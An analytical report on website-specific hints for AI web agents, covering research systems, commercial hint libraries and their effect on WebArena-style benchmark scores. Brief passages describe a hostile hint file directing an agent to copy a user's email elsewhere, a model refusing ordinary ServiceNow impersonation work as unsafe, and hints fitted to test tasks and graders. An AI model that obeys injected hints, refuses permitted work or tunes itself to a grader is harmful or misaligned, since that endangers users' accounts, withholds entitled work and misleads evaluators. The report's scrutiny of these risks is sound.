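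CUGA's design suits this method. *From Benchmarks to Business Impact* (Shlomov, Oved and colleagues, 2025) describes separate components for identifying the application, dividing the task, tracking the plan, acting on pages and answering questions about them. The system logs each component's decisions, so a developer can trace a failure to one component and change only that one.

CUGA's success rate ranges from 75.5% on the forum to 35.4% on tasks that span several sites, which were also SteP's weakest group, at 12.5%. Multiplied by the number of tasks in each group, CUGA's rates give 501 successes out of 812 tasks, so the score covers the whole benchmark. Shlomov and colleagues mention no tasks that the developers kept out of their failure analysis, so some of the 501 successes may be on tasks that the agent had failed in an earlier round and the developers had then studied.

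It is less clear how much of CUGA was specific to WebArena's sites. Shlomov and colleagues argue that the design works in new settings "without task-specific re-engineering" once developers have defined the tools for each component. That claim is about the architecture, which could still run on prompts full of tips about one site. They identify no such tips in their account of the WebArena result, but they also don't say the prompts had none, so this evidence doesn't show whether CUGA used hints to score 61.7%.

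A later round of CUGA's development is better documented. In *AgentFixer*, Mulian, Galanti and colleagues (2026) ran the agent on 24 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps that agents operate mainly through code. They used three language models in turn, which made 1,940 calls in total. They then ran 15 automatic checks on the calls for problems such as badly formatted output, contradictory instructions, and actions that didn't match the model's stated reasoning.

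They also built a tool that compares a successful and a failed attempt at the same task. In 12 of 26 such pairs, it explained the failure better than a tool given only the failed attempt, and in the other 14 it did no worse.

Based on these findings, Mulian and colleagues revised the prompts of four components. They corrected examples that contradicted the instructions and made variable names consistent. They also added worked examples of how to divide up a complex task, some general and some for the web. The web examples might contain knowledge of a particular website, depending on which sites they use, but the consistent variable names do not.

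With the new prompts, GPT-4o's average success rate on 204 WebArena tasks involving GitLab rose from 41% to 45%, and the share of tasks it solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 47% to 52%. That share rose more for two smaller models, from 38% to 46% for Llama 4 Maverick and from 35% to 42% for Mistral Medium. GPT-4o solved ten tasks that it had failed with the old prompts and failed one that it had solved.

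Because the diagnosis came from AppWorld, these gains are some evidence that the fixes were general. The evidence is weaker because, with two of the three models, the researchers also scored an intermediate version on the same 204 GitLab tasks, and those results could have influenced which changes they kept. The number of tasks also suggests that they held none back, since WebArena has 180 tasks on GitLab alone and the other 24 probably combine GitLab with another site.

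### How test tasks get into a prompt

One AppWorld failure illustrates the choice a developer faces when debugging. The user had posted a question about a T-shirt on a simulated Amazon and wanted to know whether anyone's had faded after the first wash. The agent was supposed to read the replies, but its planner selected the product reviews instead.

When an agent fails a test task, a developer could add a general instruction, such as to check which source of information the user means, or a tip about where this particular app keeps the replies to customers' questions. Either change could fix the task in the next round. The general instruction might also help on other sites, while the tip is a website-specific hint.

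Developers can fit hints to a benchmark without intending to. A developer who fixes failures one at a time will tend to add facts that the test tasks require and leave out equally true facts that they don't. Over many rounds, the prompt can become a guide to the parts of the site that the benchmark covers. Even general changes can fit the prompt to the benchmark if the developer keeps only those that raise the score.

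In SteP, the researchers planned their policies around the list of templates, then probably corrected some of the instructions after trial runs. The policy for past orders tells the agent not to keep visiting the same order page. The one for reviews explains which of several search boxes to use and advises typing only the first word of a product's name. Someone would also most likely discover the map's trouble with "CMU" by watching a search fail.

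The wording of a hint seldom shows where it came from. "Use Filter to find orders" could come from a manual, the list of test tasks or a failed attempt. The hint about the office in Pittsburgh is an exception because it is so specific. In most cases, readers can't tell unless the developers say which tasks they had looked at while writing.

IBM later planned to have the agent do some of this work. IBM Research's *Introducing CUGA* lists a feature in development that would save the agent's successful attempts and reuse them on later tasks.

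## How do agents write hints from their own runs?

Some agents write their own hints, as SteP's researchers had hoped. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, built a web agent that learns from its own attempts at tasks. Later systems differ in many details, but most follow much the same procedure:

1. **Collect trajectories.** An agent attempts tasks on a site, and the scaffold records each attempt, sometimes with a note of whether it succeeded.
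2. **Extract lessons.** A language model reads one or more trajectories and writes down what would help next time, as a tip, a list of steps or a short program.
3. **Store them.** The scaffold saves each lesson under a label, such as the site, the page address or the kind of task.
4. **Retrieve the relevant ones.** When the agent starts a task or opens a page, the scaffold looks for lessons with a matching label.
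5. **Add them to the prompt.** The agent reads the lessons together with the task.

The procedure doesn't change the model, so it also works with models that developers can't retrain. A person can usually read the lessons to check what the agent has stored.

Agent Workflow Memory stores each lesson as a "workflow", a short description of a goal followed by the steps that reach it. A model is prompted to extract routines that many tasks share and to replace particular values with placeholders, so "dry cat food" becomes "{product-name}". On WebArena's map, the agent first stored a workflow for finding a place by name. When a later task required a zip code, the agent reused those steps, added a few more and stored the result as a longer workflow.

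WebArena has no training tasks, so the agent learned from the test tasks as it worked through them. After each attempt, a language model judged whether the agent had succeeded, and the agent turned apparent successes into workflows for later tasks on the same site. With GPT-4, the agent completed 35.5% of the benchmark. SteP, which used hand-written policies and the newer GPT-4 Turbo, completed 33%.

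The workflows added somewhere between 12 and 20 points, depending on the baseline. The paper mainly compares its agent with one that scored 23.5% but also received the pages' HTML. A version of that baseline with the same view of the page as the new agent scored 15.0%, although its rates on the five sites imply a total nearer 19%.

### JEF-Hinter: one-line hints

*JEF-Hinter* (Nekoei, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2025) generates hints that are closer in form to OpenAI's tips. A language model called the hinter reads records of earlier attempts, including the page contents, the agent's reasoning and actions, and the reward, which is the benchmark's score. The hinter can work from one attempt, a pair or a larger set. Given a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, it looks for the first action where they differ.

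JEF-Hinter can also learn from failures alone. An earlier system, AutoGuide, needs a success and a failure to compare. JEF-Hinter produced hints for all 165 tasks in WebArena-Lite, while the researchers' reimplementation of AutoGuide produced hints for only 26.

A full trajectory is often too long to use, since one page can exceed 10,000 tokens and a task can take over 20 steps. A model therefore picks out the decisive steps first. The hinter, which writes the hints, then reads all of the agent's reasoning and actions but sees page contents only around those steps, which shortens its input by 80–95%. On a task that involved sorting a list of hardware, the agent succeeded 70% of the time with hints written this way and 10% of the time with hints written without selecting steps first.

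The hinter is prompted to write 200 to 800 words of analysis, a sentence naming the topic, and a one-line hint of under 256 tokens. The hint should focus on common pitfalls, strategies that work and cues in the interface, with the order of steps if there are several. It must leave out usernames, text from the task and page element IDs. One good example in the prompt is to open ServiceNow's modules from the left panel rather than the top search bar, and a bad one is to click the button with ID 123.

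These rules exclude details specific to one task but allow details specific to one site, so the advice about the left-hand panel would be useless outside ServiceNow. Nekoei and colleagues accept this and compare such hints to a person's expertise in a particular program.

An agent can search a store of hints once, using the task's goal, and then choose from the results as it works. Alternatively, a model can summarise the situation before every action and search again, which gives more specific advice but needs an extra model call at each step.

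The table shows success rates with different kinds of help. WorkArena-L1 consists of office tasks in ServiceNow, such as filling in forms and filtering lists.

| Help | WorkArena-L1, GPT-5-nano | WorkArena-L1, GPT-5-mini | WebArena-Lite, GPT-5-nano | WebArena-Lite, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 61% | 23% | 32% |
| Hints from people | 43% | 66% | not tested | not tested |
| Official documentation | 44% | 64% | 20% | 33% |
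| JEF-Hinter | 48% | 68% | 27% | 34% |

The standard error is about one point on WorkArena-L1 and three on WebArena-Lite. The seven-point gains on WorkArena-L1 are therefore unlikely to be chance, but the gains of two and four points on WebArena-Lite could easily be. When GPT-5 both wrote the hints and acted as the agent, the success rate rose from 66.1% to 77.0% on WorkArena-L1 and from 71.5% to 73.9% on MiniWoB++.

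The comparison with human-written hints is less informative because they covered only 16 difficult goals. Documentation seldom explained where to click. It helped most on a task that required "impersonating" another user, a normal ServiceNow feature. GPT-5-mini often refused that task as unsafe until it had read the documentation.

The benchmark determines whether the test tasks were new to the hinter. MiniWoB++ and WorkArena-L1 can produce many versions of a task with different details. The researchers collected trajectories on five or ten versions of each task and tested the agent on other versions of the same tasks.

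The paper describes no separate set of tasks for WebArena-Lite, and the store holds five hints for each of the benchmark's 165 tasks. The agent was probably tested on the same tasks that its hints came from, after the hinter had seen how the benchmark scored earlier attempts. One hint for finding the customer with the most cancelled orders is to filter the orders by status, sort them by billing name and look for the largest group. With this hint, the agent's score on one such task rose from 0 to 1.

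In a stricter test, Nekoei and colleagues gave the agent only hints from tasks other than the one it was attempting. The agent still improved on WorkArena-L1, but on WebArena-Lite the differences between methods were within noise.

### WebXSkill: a tool or a set of instructions

JEF-Hinter's agent has to turn each hint into clicks. *WEBXSKILL* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead stores a program and its explanation together as a "skill". Its skill for searching the WebArena shop has three steps: click the search box, type the query and press the Search button. Each step has a plain-language explanation and a description of the page element it needs.

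An agent can use the skill in two ways. In "grounded" mode, it calls the skill like a tool and supplies the search term, and the software performs all three steps. In "guided" mode, it reads the steps and carries them out itself, so it can adapt if the page looks different.

The skills came from attempts at 2,500 synthetic tasks that another AI system had invented while exploring WebArena's sites. The researchers gave that system no benchmark tasks or results. They ran each candidate skill, discarded those that failed and kept 591. The scaffold stores skills by page address and offers up to 20 that fit the current page.

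On a 154-task subset of WebArena, GPT-5 completed 59.7% of tasks without skills, 69.5% in grounded mode and 68.8% in guided mode, a difference of one task between the two modes. Qwen3.5-122B, a weaker model, completed 45.5% without skills, 48.7% in grounded mode and 53.9% in guided mode. The researchers found that Qwen was worse at recovering when an automatic sequence went wrong.

They also checked whether the synthetic tasks had duplicated the test tasks. GPT-5 scored 68.8% after they removed 196 synthetic tasks that closely resembled a test task and rebuilt the library. It scored 68.2% with skills extracted from attempts at the test tasks. The gain therefore doesn't seem to depend on practising the test tasks, although every skill came from the same sites.

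GPT-5 completed 71.9% of tasks on 11 live WebVoyager sites without skills and 85.1% with guidance learned only on WebArena. Wang, Wu and colleagues explain that step-by-step guidance still works on a different website, whereas a fixed script depends on the code of particular pages. For example, "Click the search box, type the query and press Enter" works on most shopping sites, even if their search boxes are coded differently.

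This explanation is plausible, but they didn't run the WebArena scripts on the live sites for comparison. The results for individual sites suggest that the guidance was mostly general, which makes it closer to a general prompt than to a website-specific hint. Success on ESPN rose from 59.1% to 93.2%, even though WebArena has no sports site. Guidance learned on the live sites themselves did slightly worse overall, at 82.7%, perhaps because it came from only 600 synthetic tasks.

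Some of the benefit may also come without skills. An agent that had no skills but could issue up to three actions at a time scored 74.4% on WebVoyager. On Online-Mind2Web, it scored 68.7% under the benchmark's own automatic judge, compared with 68.0% for the agent with WebArena guidance. Two other judge models scored the agent with guidance higher, by 7 and 9 points.

### WebChallenger: a map made in advance

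The agent in *WebChallenger* learns about each site from a program that explores it before the test, rather than from tasks. The program starts at the homepage and clicks the buttons and links one by one, recording where each link leads and which options each menu reveals. When a page has a long list of similar items, the program explores only one. It stops two levels below the homepage, after 500 pages, or after 12 hours.

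A language model adds a one-sentence summary of each page and page section, and the scaffold stores everything as a map of the site. When a task begins, the agent can bookmark some of the mapped pages. While it works, it also sees what is inside menus it hasn't opened. The scaffold resets the map after every task, so nothing carries over from one test task to the next.

The agent completed 58.8% of WebArena-Lite tasks with the map and 51.2% without it, using the same open model, GLM-4-32B. The site-by-site figures imply 52.1% without the map, which would make the difference 6.7 points rather than 7.6. This comparison comes close to directly measuring how much the hints help, because the agent without the map still builds the same kind of page summaries as it goes.

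The map helped most on the shop, where the agent completed six more of the 46 tasks, and on GitLab, where it completed four more of the 32. It made no difference on the forum. On the map site, where most of the work happens on one screen, the agent completed one fewer task. The way the system reads pages mattered more than the map. Replacing that method with a single prompt containing the whole page lowered the score by 17.6 points.

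A map made this way can't contain a lesson drawn from a misunderstood task, but it also leaves out much of what people put in hints. The program avoids buttons that submit, save or delete anything so that it doesn't alter the site. This means it can record where a form is, but not what happens after the agent submits it. It also can't record what a task writer means by an ambiguous word.

### SCAFFOLD: large skills made of small ones

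A flat list of skills can become repetitive, since many procedures share the same steps. In He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD*, skills can call other skills. Their worked example from the WebArena shop has three levels:

1. The simplest skills click an item with a given label or type text into a given field.
2. A search skill uses them to enter a query, open the filter and set a maximum price.
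3. A checkout skill calls the search skill, opens the cheapest result, adds it to the cart and fills in the delivery address.

In the next round of learning, the system built a fourth skill that repeats the checkout for a whole shopping list.

Each round starts with attempts at a pool of tasks. The system keeps the attempts that pass the benchmark's grader and groups those with similar instructions. A model then writes a skill for each group, which must work on another example from the group before the system keeps it. Every second round, the system also tidies its library by trying to reduce this quantity:

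F = length of all the skills + length of past successes when written out using those skills

A rarely used skill adds to the first part without shortening the second much, so the system tends to remove it. It can also merge two skills that do the same thing. After five rounds, the library had 181 skills, compared with about 470 without this step.

The system also trains the model on its own successful attempts, so its score comes only partly from stored skills. With a small 7-billion-parameter model, it completed 42.7% of WebArena tasks, compared with 31.6% for the best competing system that learns skills. Its score fell to 34.7% without this training and to 36.4% without skills that call other skills.

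He and colleagues do not describe a separate set of WebArena tasks for learning, so the 42.7% may include tasks that the agent had already practised with the benchmark's grader. The Online-Mind2Web test reduces this risk because the agent learned on sites from nine categories and was tested on sites from three others, including job listings and travel. It completed 43.5% of the new tasks with weight training and 34.0% without it, while the strongest rival completed 26.3%.

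*SCAFFOLD* also gives some support to the explanation of WebXSkill's results on live sites. Its skills normally describe a page element in words, such as "the search input", and a model finds the element on the current page. When the researchers shuffled the hidden attributes in WebArena's page code, success fell from 42.7% to 40.6% with these descriptions, and from 41.2% to 33.5% with skills that stored fixed references to the code.

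### Learning from the test tasks as they arrive

Agent Workflow Memory learned from each test task before attempting the next. *EvoWeave* (2026) tests another memory system in this way and states the rules. The agent starts with an empty memory and attempts each task once, in the benchmark's order. No benchmark labels enter the memory, so the agent never has the answer to a task in advance. Methods compared under these rules have the same opportunity to learn. The setup is a reasonable imitation of an assistant that handles one request after another on the same site.

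Unlike a score on separate tasks, this score averages results from an agent that keeps changing. The agent has no lessons to draw on in its first attempts and may have dozens by its last. On WebArena's map site, most of the improvement came within the first 40 tasks. Running the tasks in a different order could change the score.

The lessons also depend on which tasks are in the benchmark. When two tasks share a template, a workflow from the first may solve the second almost unchanged. To check this, Wang, Mao and colleagues ran their agent on 197 tasks, each from a different template. It completed 33.2%, compared with 20.5% for the agent without workflows. That gap of about 13 points is smaller than the gap on the full benchmark, which is roughly 17 points if the baseline was near 19%. Shared templates probably explain part of the original gain, but not most of it. Having fewer tasks to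 learn from could also have reduced the gain on the smaller set.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) separates three cases that an overall score can mix together: repeating the same task or a near-copy, solving a new variant of a familiar task, and applying a lesson to a different kind of task. In *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents attempt each of 155 WebArena-Lite tasks five times, so the overall score includes repeats. With GPT-5-mini, their system StepLearn averaged 59.9% over all attempts, compared with 46.5% for an agent that didn't learn. The researchers report that in most settings StepLearn was already ahead of other methods on first attempts, so its lead didn't come only from repeats.

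Researchers can avoid the overlap by building the memory on one set of tasks and testing on another. *PlugMem* divides WebArena's tasks by template, lets the agent write to its memory on one part, and largely limits it to reading that memory on the other. The agent also receives a few human demonstrations between the two parts, so the result doesn't depend only on its own experience. In *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), agents whose memory was built on 100 tasks and then frozen solved 47 to 49 of 50 new tasks, while an agent with no memory solved 39.

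Correct lessons can still fail to help on new tasks. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), which is not limited to web agents, lessons from failures on 16 tasks raised success on 86 held-out tasks by 9 to 17 points. The gain appeared only where the new tasks still caused the kind of failure the lessons addressed. For a website, this means a tip about filtering orders will add little if the remaining tasks are all about product reviews.

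### Where wrong lessons come from

An agent can draw a lesson from an attempt that only appeared to succeed. Agent Workflow Memory uses a language model to judge success, so a convincing wrong answer can become a workflow for every later task of the same kind. The harm may be modest if the system has other checks. When He and colleagues replaced WebArena's grader with a model as judge during learning, SCAFFOLD's score fell from 42.7% to 40.2%.

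The agent can also blame a failure on the wrong cause. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent picks the wrong search result because it overlooked a condition in the task. "Check all the conditions first" is a sensible lesson, but one failure doesn't show that it will help elsewhere. StepLearn uses a new rule immediately in the current attempt, then hides it from later attempts while it checks the rule's predictions. The rule returns only once enough attempts have confirmed it and confirmations make up a large enough share of the clear results. This filters out rules that misdescribe a site, but a correct prediction doesn't mean the action was useful. For example, a list may change after a click, as predicted, even if the click didn't help with the task.

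Some lessons include details that mattered only once, such as the number of a button on one page. To avoid this, SCAFFOLD requires at least two similar successes for each skill. When it accepted skills from a single success, its score fell from 42.7% to 38.1%.

Other lessons are incomplete. One WebXSkill procedure for changing an order's delivery address covered the street, city and zip code but not the menu for choosing a state. The agent was working in guided mode, where it performs each step itself. It noticed that the state hadn't changed and corrected it.

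Unreliable skills can be worse than none. When Wang, Wu and colleagues stopped checking whether each skill ran, GPT-5 completed 55.2% of the WebArena subset, compared with 59.7% without skills. Checked skills didn't help either when the researchers searched the whole library instead of matching skills to the current page; GPT-5 then completed 59.1%.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* cites evidence that giving an agent raw trajectories as memories can lower its success on new tasks in cases where more abstract lessons don't. The drop was mostly on tasks that the agent couldn't solve without a memory.

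An agent's average success rate can rise even when it does worse on some sites. When Zhao and colleagues ran Agent Workflow Memory with GPT-5-mini, its success rate averaged 49.6% over five rounds, about three points above the agent that didn't learn. Success in the shop's administration panel rose from 51.4% to 65.9%, but on GitLab it fell from 50.0% to 42.0%.

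## Which products give their agents site hints?

Several companies include site hints in the agents they offer to customers. Anthropic does so in Claude in Chrome, a browser extension that lets Claude read pages, click and type in the user's browser. Anthropic added the feature on September 29, 2025, according to its *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025). The company announced that day that Claude could navigate Slack, Google Calendar, Gmail, Google Docs and GitHub, so a user could write "schedule a meeting" without describing each click.

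Anthropic calls this "built-in knowledge" of how to navigate the five sites in a March 2026 copy of the extension's help page, *Getting started with Claude in Chrome*. The current page, *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, has the same wording and the same five names. Anthropic also writes there that it is continuously expanding Claude's site-specific capabilities, so it may have added sites without listing them.

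"Built-in knowledge" could mean training, written hints or both. Anthropic made a new model, Sonnet 4.5, the extension's default on the day it announced the feature, so some of the improvement may have come from the model. But the extension does use written hints. *Claude for Chrome Extension Internals (v1.0.56)* (sshh12, 2026), an outside developer's analysis of the code, describes how the extension builds the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every request. The extension starts with a general text from Anthropic's server, then adds the type of computer, the addresses and titles of the open tabs, and any "domain-specific skills".

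sshh12 did not publish the text of these skills, so it isn't clear how detailed they are or whether they cover the same five sites. The extension has also changed since. On many plans, its side panel now runs as a session of Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product, and may build its prompts differently.

Users can add their own hints. In the older version of the side panel, they can record themselves doing a task, and the extension turns the recording into a saved prompt with blanks for the details that vary. According to sshh12, a small model describes each step. If the user talks during the recording, the extension treats the transcript as the main evidence of the user's goal. A saved prompt for filing expenses on one company's site would be a website-specific hint, even if the user typed none of it.

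### Hints that agents write for one another

Browser Use's *Browser Harness* is open-source software that lets coding agents, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, control the user's own Chrome browser. It has a shared folder of "domain skills", files of notes about particular websites. Browser Use asks people not to write these files by hand because, it says, an agent's notes reflect what actually works in the browser. The agent writes a file when it works out something that wasn't obvious, and the user can then propose adding it to the public collection.

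Agents that learn from their own runs can store a lot of useless detail, and Browser Use tries to prevent this with writing rules. It asked for "the map, not the diary" in an early version of the agent instructions for its *browser-harness*. The table lists the main kinds of information it wants.

| What to record | Example or explanation |
|---|---|
| Address patterns | A direct route to a page, or a setting such as "?lang=en" that the address must include |
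| Stable selectors | A selector picks out an element in the page's code; labels written for screen readers tend to last |
| Private APIs | Addresses from which the page fetches its data, which the agent can often query directly |
| Interface quirks | A dropdown that saves the choice only when the user presses Escape |
| Waits | Extra time that a page needs after it seems to have loaded, with the reason |
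| Traps | Old item numbers that no longer return anything, or selectors that don't work |

Under the rules, the agent should also describe how to find a button instead of recording its pixel coordinates, which stop working when the window size, zoom or layout changes. It should not narrate the task it has just done. It must leave out passwords, login tokens and anything specific to one user, because the folder is public.

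Most of these categories resemble the tips that people wrote for WebArena. The exception is private APIs, because a tip about one can let the agent skip the visible page. Browser Use estimates that calling the API is often ten times faster than extracting the data from the page. This helps in daily work, but an agent that fetches data this way isn't demonstrating that it can operate a website.

At first, Browser Use told agents to search the domain skills folder before trying anything else and to contribute what they learned by default. By early May 2026 it had reversed the first default. In later versions of the instructions, such as those for *browser-harness*, domain skills are off unless the user changes a setting, and agents should ignore them while they are off.

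Browser Use doesn't explain the change in those instructions. The closest thing to an explanation is in the documentation of BrowserCode, a coding agent from the same company that for a time included a copy of Browser Harness. Its developers left out the whole folder of domain skills, citing "Quality + prompt-injection concerns". Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places instructions in text that an agent will read, so that the agent will obey them. BrowserCode kept the guides that work on any site, such as those for dropdowns and pop-up dialogs.

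The same worries would be a natural reason to turn the files off in Browser Harness, but that is a guess. Browser Use still invites contributions of agent-written domain skills in the November 24, 2026 release of *Browser Harness* (2026).

### Commercial libraries and site owners

Browser Use shares skills more aggressively on its hosted service, where it runs the browsers itself. Zunic's *Web Agents That Actually Learn* describes a typical problem on Google Flights. An agent types a city and presses Enter, but nothing happens, because the user has to wait for a list of suggestions and click one. Once one agent has learned this, the service can pass it on to every other customer's agents.

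After a task ends, a second agent writes the skill. It reads the first agent's whole trajectory and looks for whatever would have let that agent finish in one to three calls. One agent logging in to Canvas, a university teaching site, spent eight extra calls on a prompt from the login security service Duo about whether to trust the device. It eventually found that the button it needed has a fixed name in the page's code. The resulting skill went through three versions as later agents ran into exceptions, and Zunic reports that none of the next 254 agents had to solve the problem again.

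Browserbase, which also runs browsers for agents, publishes an open catalogue called Browse.sh. It launched with 100 skills for sites including Craigslist, Zillow and OpenTable. Each skill is a text file, sometimes with small programs attached. The one for Craigslist, the classified ads site, explains that the search page loads its data from an undocumented address, that the first number in each result is not the ad's real ID, and that the site estimates the searcher's location from their internet connection unless the request includes a postal code. An agent could discover this by trial and error, but more slowly.

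Some companies help write instructions for agents. Browse.sh has skills from partners, which it marks as verified. These partners include Ramp, a company for managing business expenses, and Lovable, a tool for building software. Browser Use publishes a file on its own documentation site that explains how an agent can sign up for an account, including the challenge it will face. A site owner is in a good position to write hints because it knows about a redesign before anyone else does. But it also has its own interests, and a shop could, for instance, advise visiting agents to start with its most profitable products.

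### How a hint reaches the agent

Many of these products, like some of the research systems, select hints by the address of the page. Composite's *Site-Specific Hints* (2026) describes this method in the company's commercial browser agent. If a user asks the agent to enter a column of figures in Google Sheets, the scaffold recognises the site's address and adds the matching hint to the prompt before the model plans its first action.

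Google Sheets is a good case for a hint because it draws its cells as an image on a canvas. The cells are missing from the page's HTML and from an accessibility tree built from that HTML, like the one Claude in Chrome builds when it reads a page. An agent can see the cells in a screenshot, but to select one it has to estimate its pixel position, and a small error selects the cell next to it.

Using the keyboard avoids most of this. The agent can click the first cell, type a figure and press Enter to move down to the next one, so it has to aim only once. A strong model will have learned ordinary spreadsheet shortcuts in training, so the hint mainly adds that they are more reliable here than clicking. Composite also suggests waiting until the formula bar above the cells has filled in before reading a cell's value from it.

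The products differ in how much text they add. Claude in Chrome puts its skills in the system prompt. When domain skills are on in Browser Harness, opening a site returns only the names of up to ten matching files, and the agent then has to read the files itself. With Browse.sh, the user installs a skill by name and mentions it in the request, so the skill doesn't have to be matched to the site's address.

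Matching hints by web address can give an agent irrelevant hints or miss relevant ones. Google Docs and Google Sheets share the domain docs.google.com, so a scaffold that checks only the domain would give an agent the hints for both. A company that runs GitLab on its own server uses a different domain, so an agent working there would not get the hints filed under gitlab.com, although most of them would be true.

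### What the companies have measured

The companies mostly report savings in time or money. Browserbase found that searching Craigslist cost about $0.22 a run without the skill and $0.12 with it, a 45% reduction. Its system needed four practice attempts to write the skill. If each attempt cost about as much as a run without the skill, the savings would cover them after nine uses. This is one task on one site, chosen by the company that publishes the skill, and the saving is probably larger than usual because the site has a hidden data source.

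Zunic's figures for Duo also measure steps saved. They don't show how many of the 254 agents would have got through the login anyway, and the first agent did so without help. Composite says hints supply the last 10% of what an agent needs, but gives no test results to support the number.

Wang and colleagues report that user satisfaction rose by 19.3% in a commercial deployment of ColorBrowserAgent, which uses a store of site tips. This figure is for the whole system, and the tips are only one part of it.

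Browser Use ran a controlled test of Browser Harness in October 2026, but the test compared browser tools and did not isolate the effect of hints. The same model was given 100 tasks with each of four tools. Browser Harness scored 60.4 out of 100, and the others scored between 56.3 and 61.0, differences small enough to be chance. The description of the test doesn't mention domain skills, which are off by default.

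### Upkeep, prompt space and trust

Whenever a change to a site's layout makes a hint wrong, a person or program has to notice and correct it. Composite therefore recommends writing hints only for sites that people use often and where agents keep failing. Its hints also include instructions for what to do if the layout has changed, which should limit the damage from outdated hints.

Browser Use's rules favour details that last, but they also ask for private APIs, which may be among the least durable. A site owner has no obligation to keep an undocumented API working, and can change it without altering anything a visitor would see. The agent would then try the old API, fail, and have to go back to the ordinary page.

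On the hosted service, agents vote on the skills they use and give a written reason. A separate agent revises the skill in response, and the service retires it if its score drops below −3. This takes less human work than checking every file, but some agents have to follow bad advice before the service removes it. If each skill starts at zero and each agent has one vote, at least four agents must vote against it.

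Hints also take up space in the prompt. Most scaffolds resend the system prompt to the model at every step, so a 1,000-token hint adds 30,000 tokens to a 30-step task, although providers often charge less for repeated text. *SteP* suggests that irrelevant instructions may also distract the model. Matching hints to the site's address reduces both problems, because an agent working in Gmail doesn't receive hints about Craigslist.

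Malicious hints are a harder problem, because an agent treats a hint as trusted advice. Browser Harness works in the user's everyday browser, which may already be logged in to email and other accounts. A hostile hint file could tell the agent to copy a message to another address as part of an otherwise normal procedure. Unwanted contributors are also a practical concern. The copy of Browser Harness in BrowserCode included a list of approved and rejected contributors, with one account rejected as a bot and another for having a fabricated profile and submitting automated changes.

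The hosted service has a model check each new skill for email addresses, login tokens and other private data. Zunic relies on the votes to catch bad skills, which should work for advice that makes tasks fail. The votes are less likely to catch a skill that completes the task but also does something harmful, because the agents using it would have no reason to vote against it.

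## Do hints change benchmark scores?

*AgentOccam* (2024) appears to contain the published test of hand-written WebArena hints that comes closest to changing only the hints. Researchers at the University of Illinois and Amazon built a web agent with no site hints, added SteP's policies to it and measured the difference. All the agents in this comparison ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations old, so the scores are out of date. The comparison still shows what the same policies did for a weak agent and for a stronger one.

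### The same policies in two agents

The researchers first reran WebArena's original plain agent, which has no site hints, and SteP, using the same model, websites and graders for both. The plain agent completed 16.5% of the 812 tasks and SteP completed 33.3%, which matches the total in SteP's own paper. SteP completed 33% of the tasks on the shop, which supports the lower of its two published figures for that site, 37% rather than 51%.

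The 17-point gap is far too large to be chance, but not all of it comes from the hints. SteP also uses worked examples and a stack that gives each subtask its own prompt. In SteP's own tests, dividing up the prompt added about ten points. If it added as much here, the hints and examples together added about seven.

AgentOccam makes the same changes for every site. It removes commands that the model tended to misuse, such as hovering and scrolling, and cuts repeated text from the pages. It also lets the model write a plan and abandon the parts that aren't working. AgentOccam completed 43.1% of the tasks, 26.6 points more than the plain agent. These general changes therefore added more than SteP's policies, examples and stack combined.

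When the researchers added SteP's policies to AgentOccam, its success rate fell to 41.1%. The table gives the number of tasks each agent completed, calculated from the published percentages.

| Site | Tasks | Plain agent | SteP | AgentOccam | AgentOccam with SteP | Change to AgentOccam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 187 | 31 | 62 | 76 | 87 | +11 |
| Administration panel | 182 | 29 | 59 | 83 | 66 | −17 |
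| GitLab | 180 | 18 | 48 | 68 | 66 | −2 |
| Map | 109 | 25 | 39 | 51 | 52 | +1 |
| Forum | 106 | 23 | 56 | 65 | 54 | −11 |
| Several sites | 48 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 9 | +2 |
| All tasks | 812 | 134 | 270 | 350 | 334 | −16 |

The policies seem to have helped on the shop and hurt on the administration panel and the forum, for a net loss of 16 tasks. That loss could easily be chance. If the two runs count as independent samples, the standard error of the difference between them is

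√(0.431 × 0.569 / 812 + 0.411 × 0.589 / 812) ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points, and the fall was only 2.0. The losses on the administration panel and the forum were 9 and 10 points, but those sites have fewer tasks, so their standard errors are about 5 and 7 points. Both agents attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison could be more precise, but it would need more than these totals.

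The result makes a gain of more than about three points unlikely, whereas SteP beat the plain agent by 17 points.

One possible reason is that a stronger agent has fewer failures for hints to fix and more successes for them to spoil. Suppose that hints turn a share f of an agent's failures into successes, and a share b of its successes into failures. If S is the success rate without hints, the uplift is

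U = f × (1 − S) − b × S

As S rises, the first part shrinks and the second grows, so U falls even if f and b stay the same. But this effect alone can't explain the difference between the two agents. For the same f and b to fit both, the policies would have to fix 28% of failures and spoil 42% of successes, and it is hard to believe that mostly accurate advice would spoil so many. More likely, the policies fixed a smaller share of AgentOccam's failures than of the plain agent's, because AgentOccam's simpler pages and commands had already dealt with many of the same problems.

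Some of the advice may also have suited AgentOccam poorly. For example, SteP's policy for finding a forum user gives the web address of the user's page, but AgentOccam has no command for opening an address, so it couldn't follow that policy directly unless the researchers had adapted it.

### One tip that helped and one that misled

The researchers also read the trajectories, and they describe one case where SteP's advice helped and one where it did harm.

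In the first, the agent has to use the contact form to draft an email asking the shop's owner for a coupon and giving a reason. SteP's policies include an instruction not to click the submit button after writing the draft. AgentOccam failed these tasks on its own but did well with SteP's policies.

The instruction not to send the email matters because the grader checks the text in the contact form after the agent has finished, and sending the email empties the form. The task doesn't specify whether to send it. *AgentOccam* reports that every capable model tested would send the email unless instructed not to in its prompt. The tip is therefore more about how the task is graded than how the shop works. It also applies outside the benchmark, because someone who asked for a draft might well object if the agent sent it.

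All of these email tasks come from one template. WebArena's templates have 3.3 tasks on average, so the tip probably accounts for only part of the shop's gain of 11.

The harmful case was on the forum site. The "Forums" page lists only some of the forums, and SteP's policies include advice to open the "Alphabetical" page for the full list. In task 639, the agent repeatedly reached an appropriate forum and then left it for the alphabetical list, explaining that the link would lead to "a more comprehensive Reddit list".

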